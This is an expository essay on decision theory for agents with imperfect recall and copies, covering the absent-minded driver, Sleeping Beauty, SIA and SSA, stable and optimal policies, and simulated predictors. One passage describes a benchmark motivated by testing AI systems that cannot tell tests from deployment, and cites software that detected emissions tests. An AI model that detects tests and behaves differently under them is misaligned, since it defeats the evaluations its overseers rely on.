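The copies can't communicate. If they could compare coins once before playing, and toss again privately if the results matched, they would win 75% of the time. With nine comparisons, they would win 99.9% of the time.

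They also play only once. Suppose instead that they play 100 times without communicating, but each remembers its own choices and whether they won. Each copy can toss a coin every game until they win, then repeat its own winning choice in every later game. On average they lose only one game, so each gets about $990, compared with $500 if they toss a new coin every time. After the first win, one copy remembers choosing A and the other remembers choosing B, so they can use these memories to choose differently, as they could have used the missing numbers.

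Finally, they have only two options. If they could choose any number from 1 to m and won whenever their choices differed, random choice would succeed with probability 1 − 1/m, or 99% for m = 100. Long nonces work for this reason. An encrypting device can't check which nonces every other device has used or undo the damage after a repeat, but there are so many possible nonces that a random choice is very unlikely to repeat one.

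Repeating the journey would not help the absent-minded driver in the same way. Suppose he makes it every night and remembers all his earlier journeys perfectly, but can't remember at an exit whether he has already passed one that evening. His memories of earlier nights are the same at both exits, so he can't use them to tell the exits apart. However many times he makes the journey, he can't average more than 4/3.

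## Choosing one act at a time with beliefs about which instance one is

An updateless agent looks for the best policy and then follows it. Most people instead update on what they observe, estimate where they probably are, and choose what to do now. An agent that decides this way can still arrive at the best policy, provided that it divides its belief between its possible locations in a way that suits its decision theory. Even then, it may settle on a much worse policy.

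### Two ways to divide belief

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday. If a fair coin lands heads, she wakes on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, having forgotten Monday. Whenever she wakes, she knows neither the day nor how the coin landed.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability of being at a place is proportional to the average number of times a run passes through it. A hundred runs of the experiment contain about 50 Monday wakings after heads, 50 Monday wakings after tails and 50 Tuesday wakings after tails, so each kind of waking has a probability of 1/3. Only the first kind follows heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

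Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Beauty gives each history its ordinary probability, conditional on her present observation occurring in it at least once. She then divides that probability equally among the places in the history where the observation occurs. Heads keeps its probability of 1/2, and the two wakings after tails get 1/4 each.

SIA is the thirders' rule and SSA, in this version, is a halfers' rule. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, both rules give heads a probability of 1/2. David Lewis defended another kind of halfing, on which learning this should raise the probability of heads to 2/3. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams before she is woken, and argues from Lewis's own principles that waking should lower her probability for heads below 1/2.

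### Which rule suits which decision theory

Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a ticket that pays $60 if the coin landed tails. If she buys at every waking for a price of c, she loses c on heads and gains 2(60 − c) on tails, for an average of 60 − 1.5c. Buying is therefore a good policy below $40 and a bad one above it. The highest price she will pay depends on both her beliefs and her decision theory:

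| | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $40 | $30 |
| EDT | $48 | $40 |

Under CDT she considers only the ticket in front of her, which is worth 2/3 × $60 = $40 with SIA and 1/2 × $60 = $30 with SSA. Under EDT, buying now is evidence that she buys at every waking, so she counts two tickets on tails. With SSA, her expected gain from buying is exactly 60 − 1.5c. With SIA, she counts the extra waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the number of tickets.

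The two mismatched pairs cost her money. An EDT agent with SIA buys at $45 and loses $7.50 per experiment on average. A CDT agent with SSA refuses to buy at $35 and misses an average gain of $7.50. In 2010 the philosopher R. A. Briggs used arguments about bets and about scoring the accuracy of beliefs to conclude more generally that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

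*A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) exposed a weakness in the evidential pairing. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer's Dutch book works against evidential halfers as well as thirders, if they take an act as evidence about what they would do with different but symmetric information.

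This can happen if Beauty's room contains red paper on one day and blue on the other, in a random order independent of the coin. She sees red at some waking with probability 1/2 on heads and with certainty on tails, so under SSA seeing red raises her credence in tails to 2/3. Seeing blue does the same. If she also takes buying on red as evidence of buying on blue, she counts two tickets on tails and will again pay up to $48 for each. Suppose she has also accepted a favourable bet on Sunday that wins $40 on heads and loses $38 on tails. If the tickets cost $45, she loses $5 overall on heads and $8 on tails. If she treated the two colours as separate decisions, her limit would go back to $40.

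### Why the best policy is stable

Jessica Taylor proved a general result in 2016 about what she called memoryless Cartesian environments. In such an environment, a run passes through a series of states. In each state, the agent makes an observation and acts, and the next state depends on that act and on chance. The agent remembers nothing except what its present observation tells it, and the expected length of a run is finite.

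A policy is stable under CDT with SIA if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else never gains by departing from it once, where the agent uses SIA to assign a probability to each place it might be. Taylor proved that every policy with the highest ex ante value is stable. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved much the same for decision trees in 1997. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later characterised all stable policies. In Cooper and colleagues' restatement of that theorem, a policy is stable if and only if the ex ante value doesn't begin to rise when the agent shifts a little probability towards any action.

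The proof compares a small change made everywhere with a full change made once. Suppose the agent becomes slightly more likely, by an amount ε, to take action a wherever it observes o. In a given run, this may change what it does at one place, with a probability of order ε. The chance that it changes two acts in the same run is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The effect on the ex ante value is therefore ε times the effect of a single deviation at each place, weighted by how often a run passes through that place. SIA uses the same weights, divided by their total so that they add up to 1. Hence

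∂V/∂π(a | o) = N(o) × EU(a | o),

where V is the ex ante value, N(o) is the average number of times a run produces the observation o, and EU(a | o) is the expected utility of doing a just once, under CDT with SIA. If some other action had a higher expected utility than one the agent uses, shifting a little probability to it would raise V, so the policy could not have been the best.

The original driver's plan passes the test because the slope of the ex ante value and the gain from a single deviation are both zero at p = 2/3.

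The best policy is also stable under EDT with SSA, for a simpler reason. An evidential agent imagines changing its act at every place where it observes o. SSA divides the probability of a history by the number of such places, and summing over the places multiplies it by the same number. These factors cancel, leaving the ex ante value without the contribution of histories in which o never occurs, which the response to o does not affect. The agent therefore chooses the response to o that is best ex ante, given its responses to other observations.

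These results also apply to predictors that work by simulating the agent. In counterfactual mugging, suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega asks a simulated agent for $10 and pays the real agent $100 if the simulation agrees. An agent that hears the request is then equally likely to be the simulation after heads or the real agent after tails, so paying has an expected value of $45, the same as before the toss. The agent has updated on hearing that the coin landed tails, but the simulation hears this too, so the coin may have landed heads.

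Demski's post *CDT=EDT=UDT* applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Omega shows a simulated agent $1,000 in the large box and $100 in the small one, and fills the large box for the real agent only if the simulation leaves the small one. An agent that sees two full boxes can't be sure they are really full, because it may be the simulation. If it always takes just the large box, it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Taking both boxes would cost the real agent $900 in the first case and gain it $100 in the second, so keeping to the policy is better by $400 on average.

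### Stable policies that are not the best

The converse of Taylor's theorem fails badly. In a comment on Demski's post, Dai changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for passing both. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his policy is worth

(1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p².

He should obviously continue every time. But suppose he expects always to leave. He is then certain that he is at the first exit. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1, so he leaves. A third policy is stable as well:

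| Chance of continuing | Ex ante value | Stable under CDT with SIA | Stable under EDT with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

At p = 1/4, SIA puts the probability of being at the first exit at 4/5. Leaving is worth 4/5 × 1 = 0.8, and continuing is worth 4/5 × 0.5 + 1/5 × 2 = 0.8, so the driver has no reason to change. Yet this policy has the lowest ex ante value of all. The slope of the ex ante value is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, and an agent that considers one act at a time can't tell which it has found.

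Dai thought the example made CDT with SIA look "obviously crazy". EDT with SSA avoids the trap, because the driver supposes that if he continues at this exit, he continues at both. But an agent using EDT with SSA can still be trapped in other problems, where its observations differ. The agent stuck at $10 sees how the coin landed. To escape, it would have to change its responses to heads and to tails together, but under EDT with SSA it changes only one at a time.

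Dai ranked CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA and UDT1.0 by how well an agent using each can coordinate its instances. Demski had suggested that the three are equivalent, but accepted Dai's correction. Under CDT with SIA, an agent can't coordinate even instances that observe the same thing. Under EDT with SSA, it can coordinate those, but not instances with different observations. Under UDT1.0, it can probably coordinate some instances with different observations, but in other cases it needs UDT1.1. Tewolde and colleagues prove the part of this ranking that concerns trees. They show that every best policy is stable under EDT with SSA, and that every policy stable under EDT with SSA is stable under CDT with SIA, but that neither converse holds.

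### Teams that share one policy

The same mathematics applies to separate machines that run one policy. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) consider teams whose members all receive the same payoff and occupy interchangeable positions. They prove that if no small change to the shared policy would improve the team's payoff, no single member can improve it by changing its own behaviour, however drastically. The shared policy only has to be locally optimal, which is much easier to achieve than global optimality.

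Their example has two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both taxis follow the policy of serving the home-going group with probability p, the average payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.5 when each taxi tosses a fair coin. Assigning one taxi to each group would give 2. But if one taxi is tossing a coin, the other gets 1.5 on average whichever group it serves.

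In another version, each group needs both taxis, so the payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Choosing by fair coin is again an equilibrium, but it is now the worst shared policy, like the driver's p = 1/4.

If engineers train one policy for a whole team by small improvements until it stops getting better, retraining a single member will not improve the team's results, and they would have to change at least two. This guarantee does not cover several members drifting at once. If one taxi begins to go home 60% of the time, the other gets 1.6 by going to work and 1.4 by going home, so it should stop tossing its coin. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside some degenerate games, a locally best shared policy can withstand small joint changes only if it is deterministic. When they generated games with random payoffs for two to five players, the best shared policy they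 found was randomised, and so unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

A team may also do better if all its members choose the same act. Suppose ten robots get 1 if they all choose a, 1 + ε if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. If each robot uses a private coin to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one chooses b about 39% of the time, so the expected payoff is about 0.39 × (1 + ε). Unless ε is more than about 1.6, the robots should all choose a.

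### How hard it is to find the best policy

The ex ante value of a policy is a polynomial in its probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues show that, conversely, any polynomial is the value function of some decision tree with imperfect recall. To build a tree for 2x²y − 3xyz, for example, let x, y and z be the probabilities of answering yes to three different questions. A fair coin decides which questions the agent faces. On heads, it faces the first question twice and the second once, and gets 4 if it says yes every time. On tails, it faces each question once, and gets −6 if it says yes every time. All other outcomes are worth 0. The expected payoff is ½ × 4x²y − ½ × 6xyz = 2x²y − 3xyz.

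Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even in trees with a single information set and paths of only three steps. It is also NP-hard without absentmindedness, when no run reaches an information set twice. But with perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy quickly.

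Weaker kinds of stability are easier to achieve. A policy that is stable under CDT with SIA corresponds to a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, where no small shift of probability brings a first-order gain. A computer can look for one by starting from any policy and repeatedly adjusting it to increase expected utility. Finding one very precisely may still take a long time, but it is not NP-hard, given some conditions on the tree and a standard assumption of complexity theory. Stability under EDT with SSA is not easier to achieve in general, because when there is only one information set, a stable policy is the best policy.

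Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, extend the analysis to several players, where considering one act at a time has another advantage. If players can change their whole policies, a game with imperfect recall may have no equilibrium. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, treat a player's different occasions for acting as separate selves and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium among these selves.

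### Sixty-one test problems

In 2026 Tewolde and colleagues published the first set of benchmarks for such problems, with 61 instances in three families. They give two practical motives, testing and privacy. A test of an AI system in simulation shows how it will behave later only if the system can't tell the test from real use, so it must also forget whether it has been tested. They cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which car software detected emissions tests. As for privacy, people might be more willing to share their medical history with a system that looks for blood donors if it forgot everyone it found unsuitable.

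The first family consists of simulated tests followed by deployment. In the second, the agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable candidates. It remembers the suitable candidates it finds but forgets the others, so a deterministic agent could keep checking the same unsuitable one for ever. Randomising therefore helps here too. The third family consists of randomly generated trees, the largest of which have over 20 million nodes.

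The researchers compared three approaches. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the best policy and proves that no other policy is better. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities in small steps that increase the policy's value, and AMSGrad is a refinement that adapts the size of the steps. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching in 2000, and computer scientists later used it with great success in poker. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have gained than the agent's current mixture. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. A variant, RM+, resets negative totals to zero.

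| Method | Finished | Matched the best value any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| RM+ | 90% | 70% |

Gurobi finishes when it proves that a policy is optimal, and the other methods finish when they reach a KKT point to within a small tolerance. Gurobi finished only on small trees. On a test-and-deployment problem with 540,000 nodes, it reached a value of 6.41 before time ran out, while the other methods all reached 8.54 within three minutes. On a random tree with 18 million nodes, gradient descent took two and a half hours and RM+ took 24 minutes. The comparison was generous to the gradient methods, because the researchers reported the best of four step sizes for gradient descent and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad, whereas regret matching has nothing to tune.

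Inferior stable policies also occurred in practice. On a random tree with 35,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 1.00 but did not prove it optimal. The other methods stopped at policies worth between 0.92 and 0.95 that no small change would improve.

### Supposing that one may be the prediction

If the best policy is always stable under CDT with SIA, a causal decision theorist might use the theorem to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues ask how widely this justification applies. In the simplest case, a perfect predictor simulates the agent, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Taking one box then causes a gain of $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and a loss of $1,000 if it is real, for an average gain of $499,500. This assumes that the simulation cares how much the real agent gets.

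A predictor that is right 75% of the time can work by tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it runs a simulation. The agent then chooses once on heads and twice on tails, much as Beauty wakes. SIA gives it a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, so taking one box gains

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667.

The agent makes 1.5 choices per run on average, and 1.5 times this gain is $499,000, the difference between the ex ante values of $750,000 and $251,000.

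Other kinds of dependence are harder to model. Cooper and colleagues imagine Dorothea, who faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora wakes twice to decide, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so at both wakings. Whatever Theodora does, cooperating costs Dorothea 2, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

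F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Simulations can reproduce this formula. At each waking, Theodora simulates Dorothea three times, then with probability 5/6 does what the majority of the simulations did, and otherwise does the opposite. Six simulations run for every real Dorothea, so under SIA Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. Her policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², and three values of p are stable. The best policy is p = 0.88, worth about 2.19. The policy p = 0 is worth 2.08, and p = 0.36 is the worst possible policy, worth 1.68.

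Some predictors can't work by sampling the agent's acts. Suppose a predictor fills a box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent takes a certain action. It must then fill the box if the agent decides by tossing a fair coin, and leave it empty if the agent never takes the action. But however many simulations the predictor runs, a fair coin might by chance produce the same results as an agent that never takes the action, and the predictor would then have to leave the box empty. Larger and larger samples can still approximate any continuous dependence on p, and the best policies for the approximations approach the best policy for the original problem.

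Cooper and colleagues also propose a rule that involves no simulations. The more strongly another part of the world responds to small changes in the agent's policy, the more credence the agent gives to being that part. If the response has a slope everywhere, every best policy is stable under CDT with these beliefs. The proof again matches one-off deviations to the slope of the ex ante value.

But the beliefs are far from unique. In a second version of the twins' problem, Theodora's response involves a square root, and the best policy is to always cooperate. One acceptable set of beliefs gives Dorothea a 2/3 chance of being Theodora and another gives 5/6, while approximating the problem with many simulations brings her chance of being one of Theodora's simulations close to 1. Cooperating is stable in every case. It is hard to regard all these numbers as estimates of where Dorothea is. They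 look more like a way to account for how Theodora responds to her. A causal theorist who is sure of being Dorothea has been given little reason to adopt any of them.

The theorems don't apply to the predictor that puts a dollar in whichever box the agent is less likely to pick, because its response changes suddenly at p = 1/2. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs can make the best policy stable under CDT. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, gives none to situations that can't arise, and believes that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to choose it too.

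The other limit is that the theorems require each instance to randomise independently, a condition that Cooper and colleagues show is necessary. Suppose two copies get $1 each if both choose A, nothing if both choose B, and $2 each if they differ. If they randomise independently, choosing A with probability p earns each copy an average of 4p − 3p² dollars, as in the driver's original problem, and the best policy is p = 2/3. If their random numbers come from the same seed, the copies always make the same choice, so the best policy is always to choose A, which earns $1 each. But a causal agent that expects the other copy to choose A would rather choose B and get $2. The only stable policy is still p = 2/3, which now earns an average of 67 cents.

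## What makes two agents copies, and when they cannot be told apart

Two copies that run the same program and observe the same thing must act alike if they share a random seed, but they may act differently if their random numbers are independent. What one can infer about their choices therefore depends on how they are alike, including whether they share a seed.

### Four kinds of likeness

Two agents can be called copies in four senses. They may run the same program, or run the same program and also receive the same observation. They may have experiences that feel the same. Or they may be qualitatively identical, so that any description true of one, including its relations to everything around it, is also true of the other.

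If twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma share only a program, one may cooperate while the other defects, for instance because their cells are different colours and the program responds to the colour. If they also receive the same observation and the program is deterministic, they must act alike. If the program can instead make private random draws, they must be equally likely to cooperate, but their actions may differ. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that identical copies might each accept a gamble with some probability, but that this probability would be the same for both.

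Twins whose experiences feel the same may still have different probabilities of cooperating. They may hear the same offer in the same mood and decide differently because their brains differ in a way that neither can feel. Conversely, two copies of a simple program can receive the same observation without having any experiences.

A case with coloured cells shows another difference between feeling the same and observing the same. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, imagines a thousand Dakotas, a student and her duplicates, each in a cell of a slightly different colour. The colours run from green at cell 0 through blue to red at cell 500, then back through yellow to green. Neighbouring cells look the same. If Dakotas whose cells looked the same had to act alike, cell 0 would have to match cell 1, cell 1 would have to match cell 2, and so on up to cell 500, so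 the policy "A on green, B on red" would be impossible, which is absurd. The Dakotas could, for example, choose A with a probability that falls by 0.2 percentage points per cell, from 100% at green to 0% at red.

Twins who are qualitatively identical when they decide must act alike if the laws of nature are deterministic and apply to both in the same way. If the laws allow for chance, one twin may cooperate while the other defects.

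The driver at his two exits and a predictor's simulation have some of these kinds of likeness but not others:

| Kind of likeness | Does it force the same act? | Does the driver have it at both exits? | Does a simulation share it with the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program | No | Yes | Yes, if it runs the agent's program |
| Same program and observation | Yes, unless each draws at random | Yes, if the exits look alike | Only if it also sees what the agent sees |
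| Experiences that feel the same | No | Yes, if the exits look alike | Perhaps not, as it may feel nothing |
| Qualitative identity | Yes, in a deterministic world | No | No |

The driver isn't qualitatively identical at the two exits, since by the second he has driven further and has less petrol. He could tell the exits apart if he remembered how much petrol he set out with and looked at the gauge. Because he can't tell them apart, his policy can't depend on the difference.

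A simulation doesn't have to resemble the agent physically either. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) allows a replica to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. Its observations matter much more. In the bomb problem, the best policy depended on whether the simulation had seen a bomb.

### Why twins choose alike

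Lewis argues that another prisoner can serve as the replica. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the $1,000. Neither can affect whether they receive their own million, so each faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner in place of the predictor.

EDT and CDT disagree even about prisoners who match only slightly more often than chance. Suppose you think the other prisoner will match your choice with probability m, whichever choice you make. Under EDT, declining is then worth m × $1,000,000 and taking the $1,000 is worth $1,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000,000, so declining is worth more if m is above 0.5005. Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were, because his choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million. He sees the likeness as evidence of what the other prisoner will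 do, but not as a reason to decline.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accepts the comparison only for some cases, and Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects it altogether. One possible objection is that if twins are certain to choose alike, the outcomes in which only one takes the money can't happen, and without them there is no dilemma. This is a fair objection for perfect twins, but if the prisoners' choices match 60% of the time, all four outcomes can happen and the two decision theories still disagree.

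Even exact likeness doesn't guarantee a correlation. Lewis mentions in a footnote that if both prisoners tend to choose at random, every theory recommends taking the $1,000. Once your coin has landed, the result tells you nothing about your twin's coin. But your decision to toss it is still evidence that your twin is tossing one too, so private coins break the link between the twins' acts without breaking the link between their policies. If each twin declines with probability p, each gets an average of

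$1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1. An updateless twin therefore declines without tossing a coin.

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thinks likeness can give more than evidence. He imagines walking up to what seems to be a huge mirror and touching flesh instead of glass. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the figure in front of him is his double. He can't cause his double to throw a stone, but if he threw one at a bird on his side, his double would throw one at the matching bird, so he can ensure that both birds die by throwing his own stone. He calls this "quasi-causation" and considers it as good as causation for getting things done.

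Leslie extends this to imperfect replicas. With a million minutes of freedom at stake against a thousand, he thinks he could have good grounds to cooperate with an imitator that failed to match him 49% of the time, which is just within Lewis's threshold.

Leslie and Lewis disagree about what would happen if the agent chose differently. Leslie holds the symmetry between the agent and his double fixed, so the double would also have chosen differently, whereas Lewis holds the other prisoner's choice fixed because the agent cannot cause it to change. Facts about the replica won't settle this, since both can agree on how reliably it matches the agent's choice.

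In the LessWrong discussion of the numbered copies, Dai distinguished two possible sources of the link. Agents with the same source code act alike on the same input because they do the same calculation, without needing to know anything about each other. Agents with different code might instead coordinate by predicting each other. Nesov considered prediction the more general explanation. On this view, each player reasons about another player who is reasoning about it, and identical players are a special case.

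Dai couldn't see how mutual prediction would work and asked for a demonstration on the numbered copies. One difficulty is that if each player predicts the other by simulating it in full, neither will finish. Agents that share code avoid this regress, but such pairs are much rarer.

Armstrong describes a self-fulfilling belief, in which identical agents believe that they will decide alike, act on that belief, and so do decide alike. If they instead believe that they will decide differently, they both act on that belief too, so they still decide alike and the belief is false. Deterministic copies without numbers therefore can't win the A-or-B game by trusting each other to differ.

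### Where the program ends and the input begins

In the same discussion, one participant asked what a copy is if there is no formal setting. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary between a program and its input, which is partly a matter of choice. One can describe two robots with different memories as running different programs, or as running one program that takes their memories as input, as Dai's program S does. At the extreme, one can describe any two computers as running the same program, an interpreter, with different code as input. Saying that two agents run the same program therefore means little until someone specifies what counts as the program.

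Comparing programs by their behaviour seems more sensible than comparing their code. Two differently written programs whose outputs match on every input can be treated as copies when choosing a policy. But no general method can determine whether two arbitrary programs match in this way.

The reply in the discussion was that, because the problem is so hard, it is reasonable to start with agents that can read each other's full source code. Decision trees also avoid the question, because whoever draws the tree chooses the information sets. One can then calculate the best policy, but this doesn't show whether the information sets were right.

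### Two spheres and two coins

If two agents are as alike as possible, it is unclear whether each can have its own coin. An old problem about identity helps explain why.

Leibniz held that no two things exactly resemble each other, a principle now known as the identity of indiscernibles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* distinguishes a strong version, which covers only a thing's intrinsic properties, from a weak version, which also covers its relations to other things. Exact copies in different rooms violate the strong version but not the weak one, because they have different surroundings.

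Agents can use such relations only if they can observe them. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, three identical spheres lie at distances of 3, 4 and 5 units from one another. Each sphere has a different pair of distances to the other two, so three copies, one on each sphere, could measure these distances and use them to tell themselves apart. If every distance were 2 units, all three copies would get the same measurements.

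Black (1952), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, attacks the principle with a universe that contains only two iron spheres, each a mile in diameter and exactly alike. In Black's dialogue, one speaker suggests that a traveller might name the spheres Castor and Pollux. The other replies that a visitor who named a sphere would have changed the universe, in which there was originally no way to pick one out. When Omega numbers two copies, it likewise introduces a way to pick one out.

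The speakers then imagine a more complicated universe, in which everything on one side of a plane has a duplicate on the other, including the Battle of Waterloo. One speaker supposes that the inhabitants might not believe in their duplicates until they and their duplicates first behaved differently. The other objects that different behaviour would break the symmetry, and the first speaker withdraws the suggestion.

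In such a universe, you and your twin can't have private coins. Your coins always land the same way, so they work as one shared coin and you always lose the A-or-B game. Even a visible difference may not help. Black's speakers notice that if your heart is on the left, your mirror twin's is on the right. But each of you sees the other as reversed, so the policy "choose A if the other person is reversed" makes you both choose A.

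The assumption that the universe is symmetrical for all time rules out the suggestion. A universe could instead be symmetrical only until now. If its laws involve chance, your coin may land heads while your twin's lands tails, even though nothing distinguished the two of you before the toss. Perfectly alike agents can therefore have private coins, but they stop being perfectly alike once the coins land differently.

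If the laws are deterministic and apply equally to both sides, a universe that is symmetrical now will stay symmetrical. Private coins can then land differently only if the agents' situations already differ, such as in the air around their coins. The toss turns a difference too small to notice into one the agents can see. Leslie gives a similar example from chaos theory, in which the gravity of a spectator soon affects the paths of billiard balls on a frictionless table.

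In a deterministic world, the starting conditions settle the result of a coin toss in advance, so it is as fixed as the number on a hidden card. This weakens the contrast between randomness and observation but doesn't remove it, because numbered copies know beforehand that their labels will differ, while copies with private coins don't know whether their results will differ.

Defenders of Leibniz's principle can answer that Black has described only one sphere. It might lie in a curved space, where someone who leaves it in a straight line returns to it, or it might be in two places at once. If the twins were likewise one person, the A-or-B game would have only one player, who could never choose differently from himself.

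R. M. Adams objected that a scratch may be all that keeps an arrangement from being perfectly symmetrical. Suppose one sphere in a row has a scratch and the spheres are otherwise identical. Anyone who relies on curved space must say that space would have had a different shape without the scratch, which is hard to believe. Coin tosses make the one-person reply harder to believe for the same reason. If one coin could land heads while the other landed tails, it seems that there were already two coins and two people tossing them.

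### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Agents that can't tell which copy they are may still have beliefs about it. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. Dr Evil then receives a message from a group of philosophers, and he knows it is true. They have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders.

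Elga argues that Dr Evil should now think he is as likely to be the duplicate as to be Dr Evil, and should surrender. The general principle is that subjectively indistinguishable situations in the same possible world deserve equal credence. It applies only within one world, so it doesn't require you to give a world in which you are a deluded brain in a vat the same credence as the world you think you live in.

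To support the principle, Elga considers a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate then wake in indistinguishable states. The argument has three premises about what Al should believe when he wakes:

- The probability of heads is 10%.
- If he learns that he is Al, the probability of heads is still 10%.
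- If he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, the probability of heads is again 10%.

By the second premise, "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". By the third, so is "tails, and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45% each. "Heads, and I am Al" then has probability 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads, and I am the duplicate". Al should give himself an even chance of being the duplicate.

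The third premise is controversial, and Elga defends it by changing the story so that only one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they put Al into one. Whoever wakes knows that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads. Before going to sleep, Al gave heads a probability of 10%. Elga argues that waking gives him no new evidence about the coin, so he should still give heads 10%, even though he remembers being Al.

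Weatherson rejects this step because it treats a question with unknown odds as though it had known odds. In a parallel case, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack's horse has won, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. She had good reason to give a roll of 2 a probability of 1/6, but she has no reason to give horse 2 any particular chance of winning. Her uncertainty about the horses may therefore spread to the die, just as Al's uncertainty about who he is may spread to the coin.

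Weatherson suggests using a range of probabilities in such cases. Al could give "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" the same range, say 20% to 80%, and so treat them alike without giving each a probability of 50%. Another objection to Elga is that the third premise is justified only if one already accepts equal credence.

The difference between 50% and a range may not affect what Dr Evil should do. Suppose that destroying the Earth is worth 10 to him, torture is worth −100, and surrendering is worth 0 whoever he is. If he cares only about himself and has probability d of being the duplicate, refusing to surrender is worth

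10(1 − d) − 100d = 10 − 110d.

Refusing is better only if d is below 1/11, or about 9%. He should surrender at 50%, and at every probability between 20% and 80%. But if his range runs from 0% to 100%, as Weatherson allows, it doesn't settle what he should do.

Equal credence is also harder to defend when someone has infinitely many duplicates. If the duplicates have serial numbers, she must give each number a probability of zero, although she is certain to have one of them. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities in an infinite list must add up to the probability that one of them is true. Some theorists reject the rule for independent reasons, so the case isn't decisive. Weatherson also uses the coloured cells against equal credence. If neighbouring cells deserve equal credence, a Dakota who can see green should think herself as likely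 to be in the red cell as in the green one. Weatherson admits that a better definition can avoid this problem, one on which two cells are alike only if they are indistinguishable from all the same cells.

The dispute is still open. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines a stronger principle, which gives every person at every moment in a world the same prior probability. Some cosmological theories predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and have random experiences for a moment. If most of those who share your evidence are Boltzmann brains, this principle implies that you can't both accept such a theory and trust your senses.

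The alternative is to give less weight to people who are deceived, but this can have the odd result that a fair coin's prior probability of heads is not 1/2. Suppose someone sees a green room on Monday and then dies. A fair coin decides who appears on Tuesday. On tails, it is another person in a green room. On heads, it is someone deceived by green light into thinking their white room is green. Suppose a deceived person counts for a tenth as much, and that on Monday heads and tails are equally likely. With heads, the relative weights are 1 for Monday and 0.1 for Tuesday. With tails, they are 1 for each day. Heads therefore has a prior probability of 1.1/3.1, or about 35%.

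### Whose payoffs count

An updateless agent can choose a policy without assigning probabilities to which copy it is within a world, but it must know how much weight to give each copy's payoff. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, a version of updateless decision theory for problems involving copies, uses only the ordinary probabilities, the links between the copies' decisions and what the agent values.

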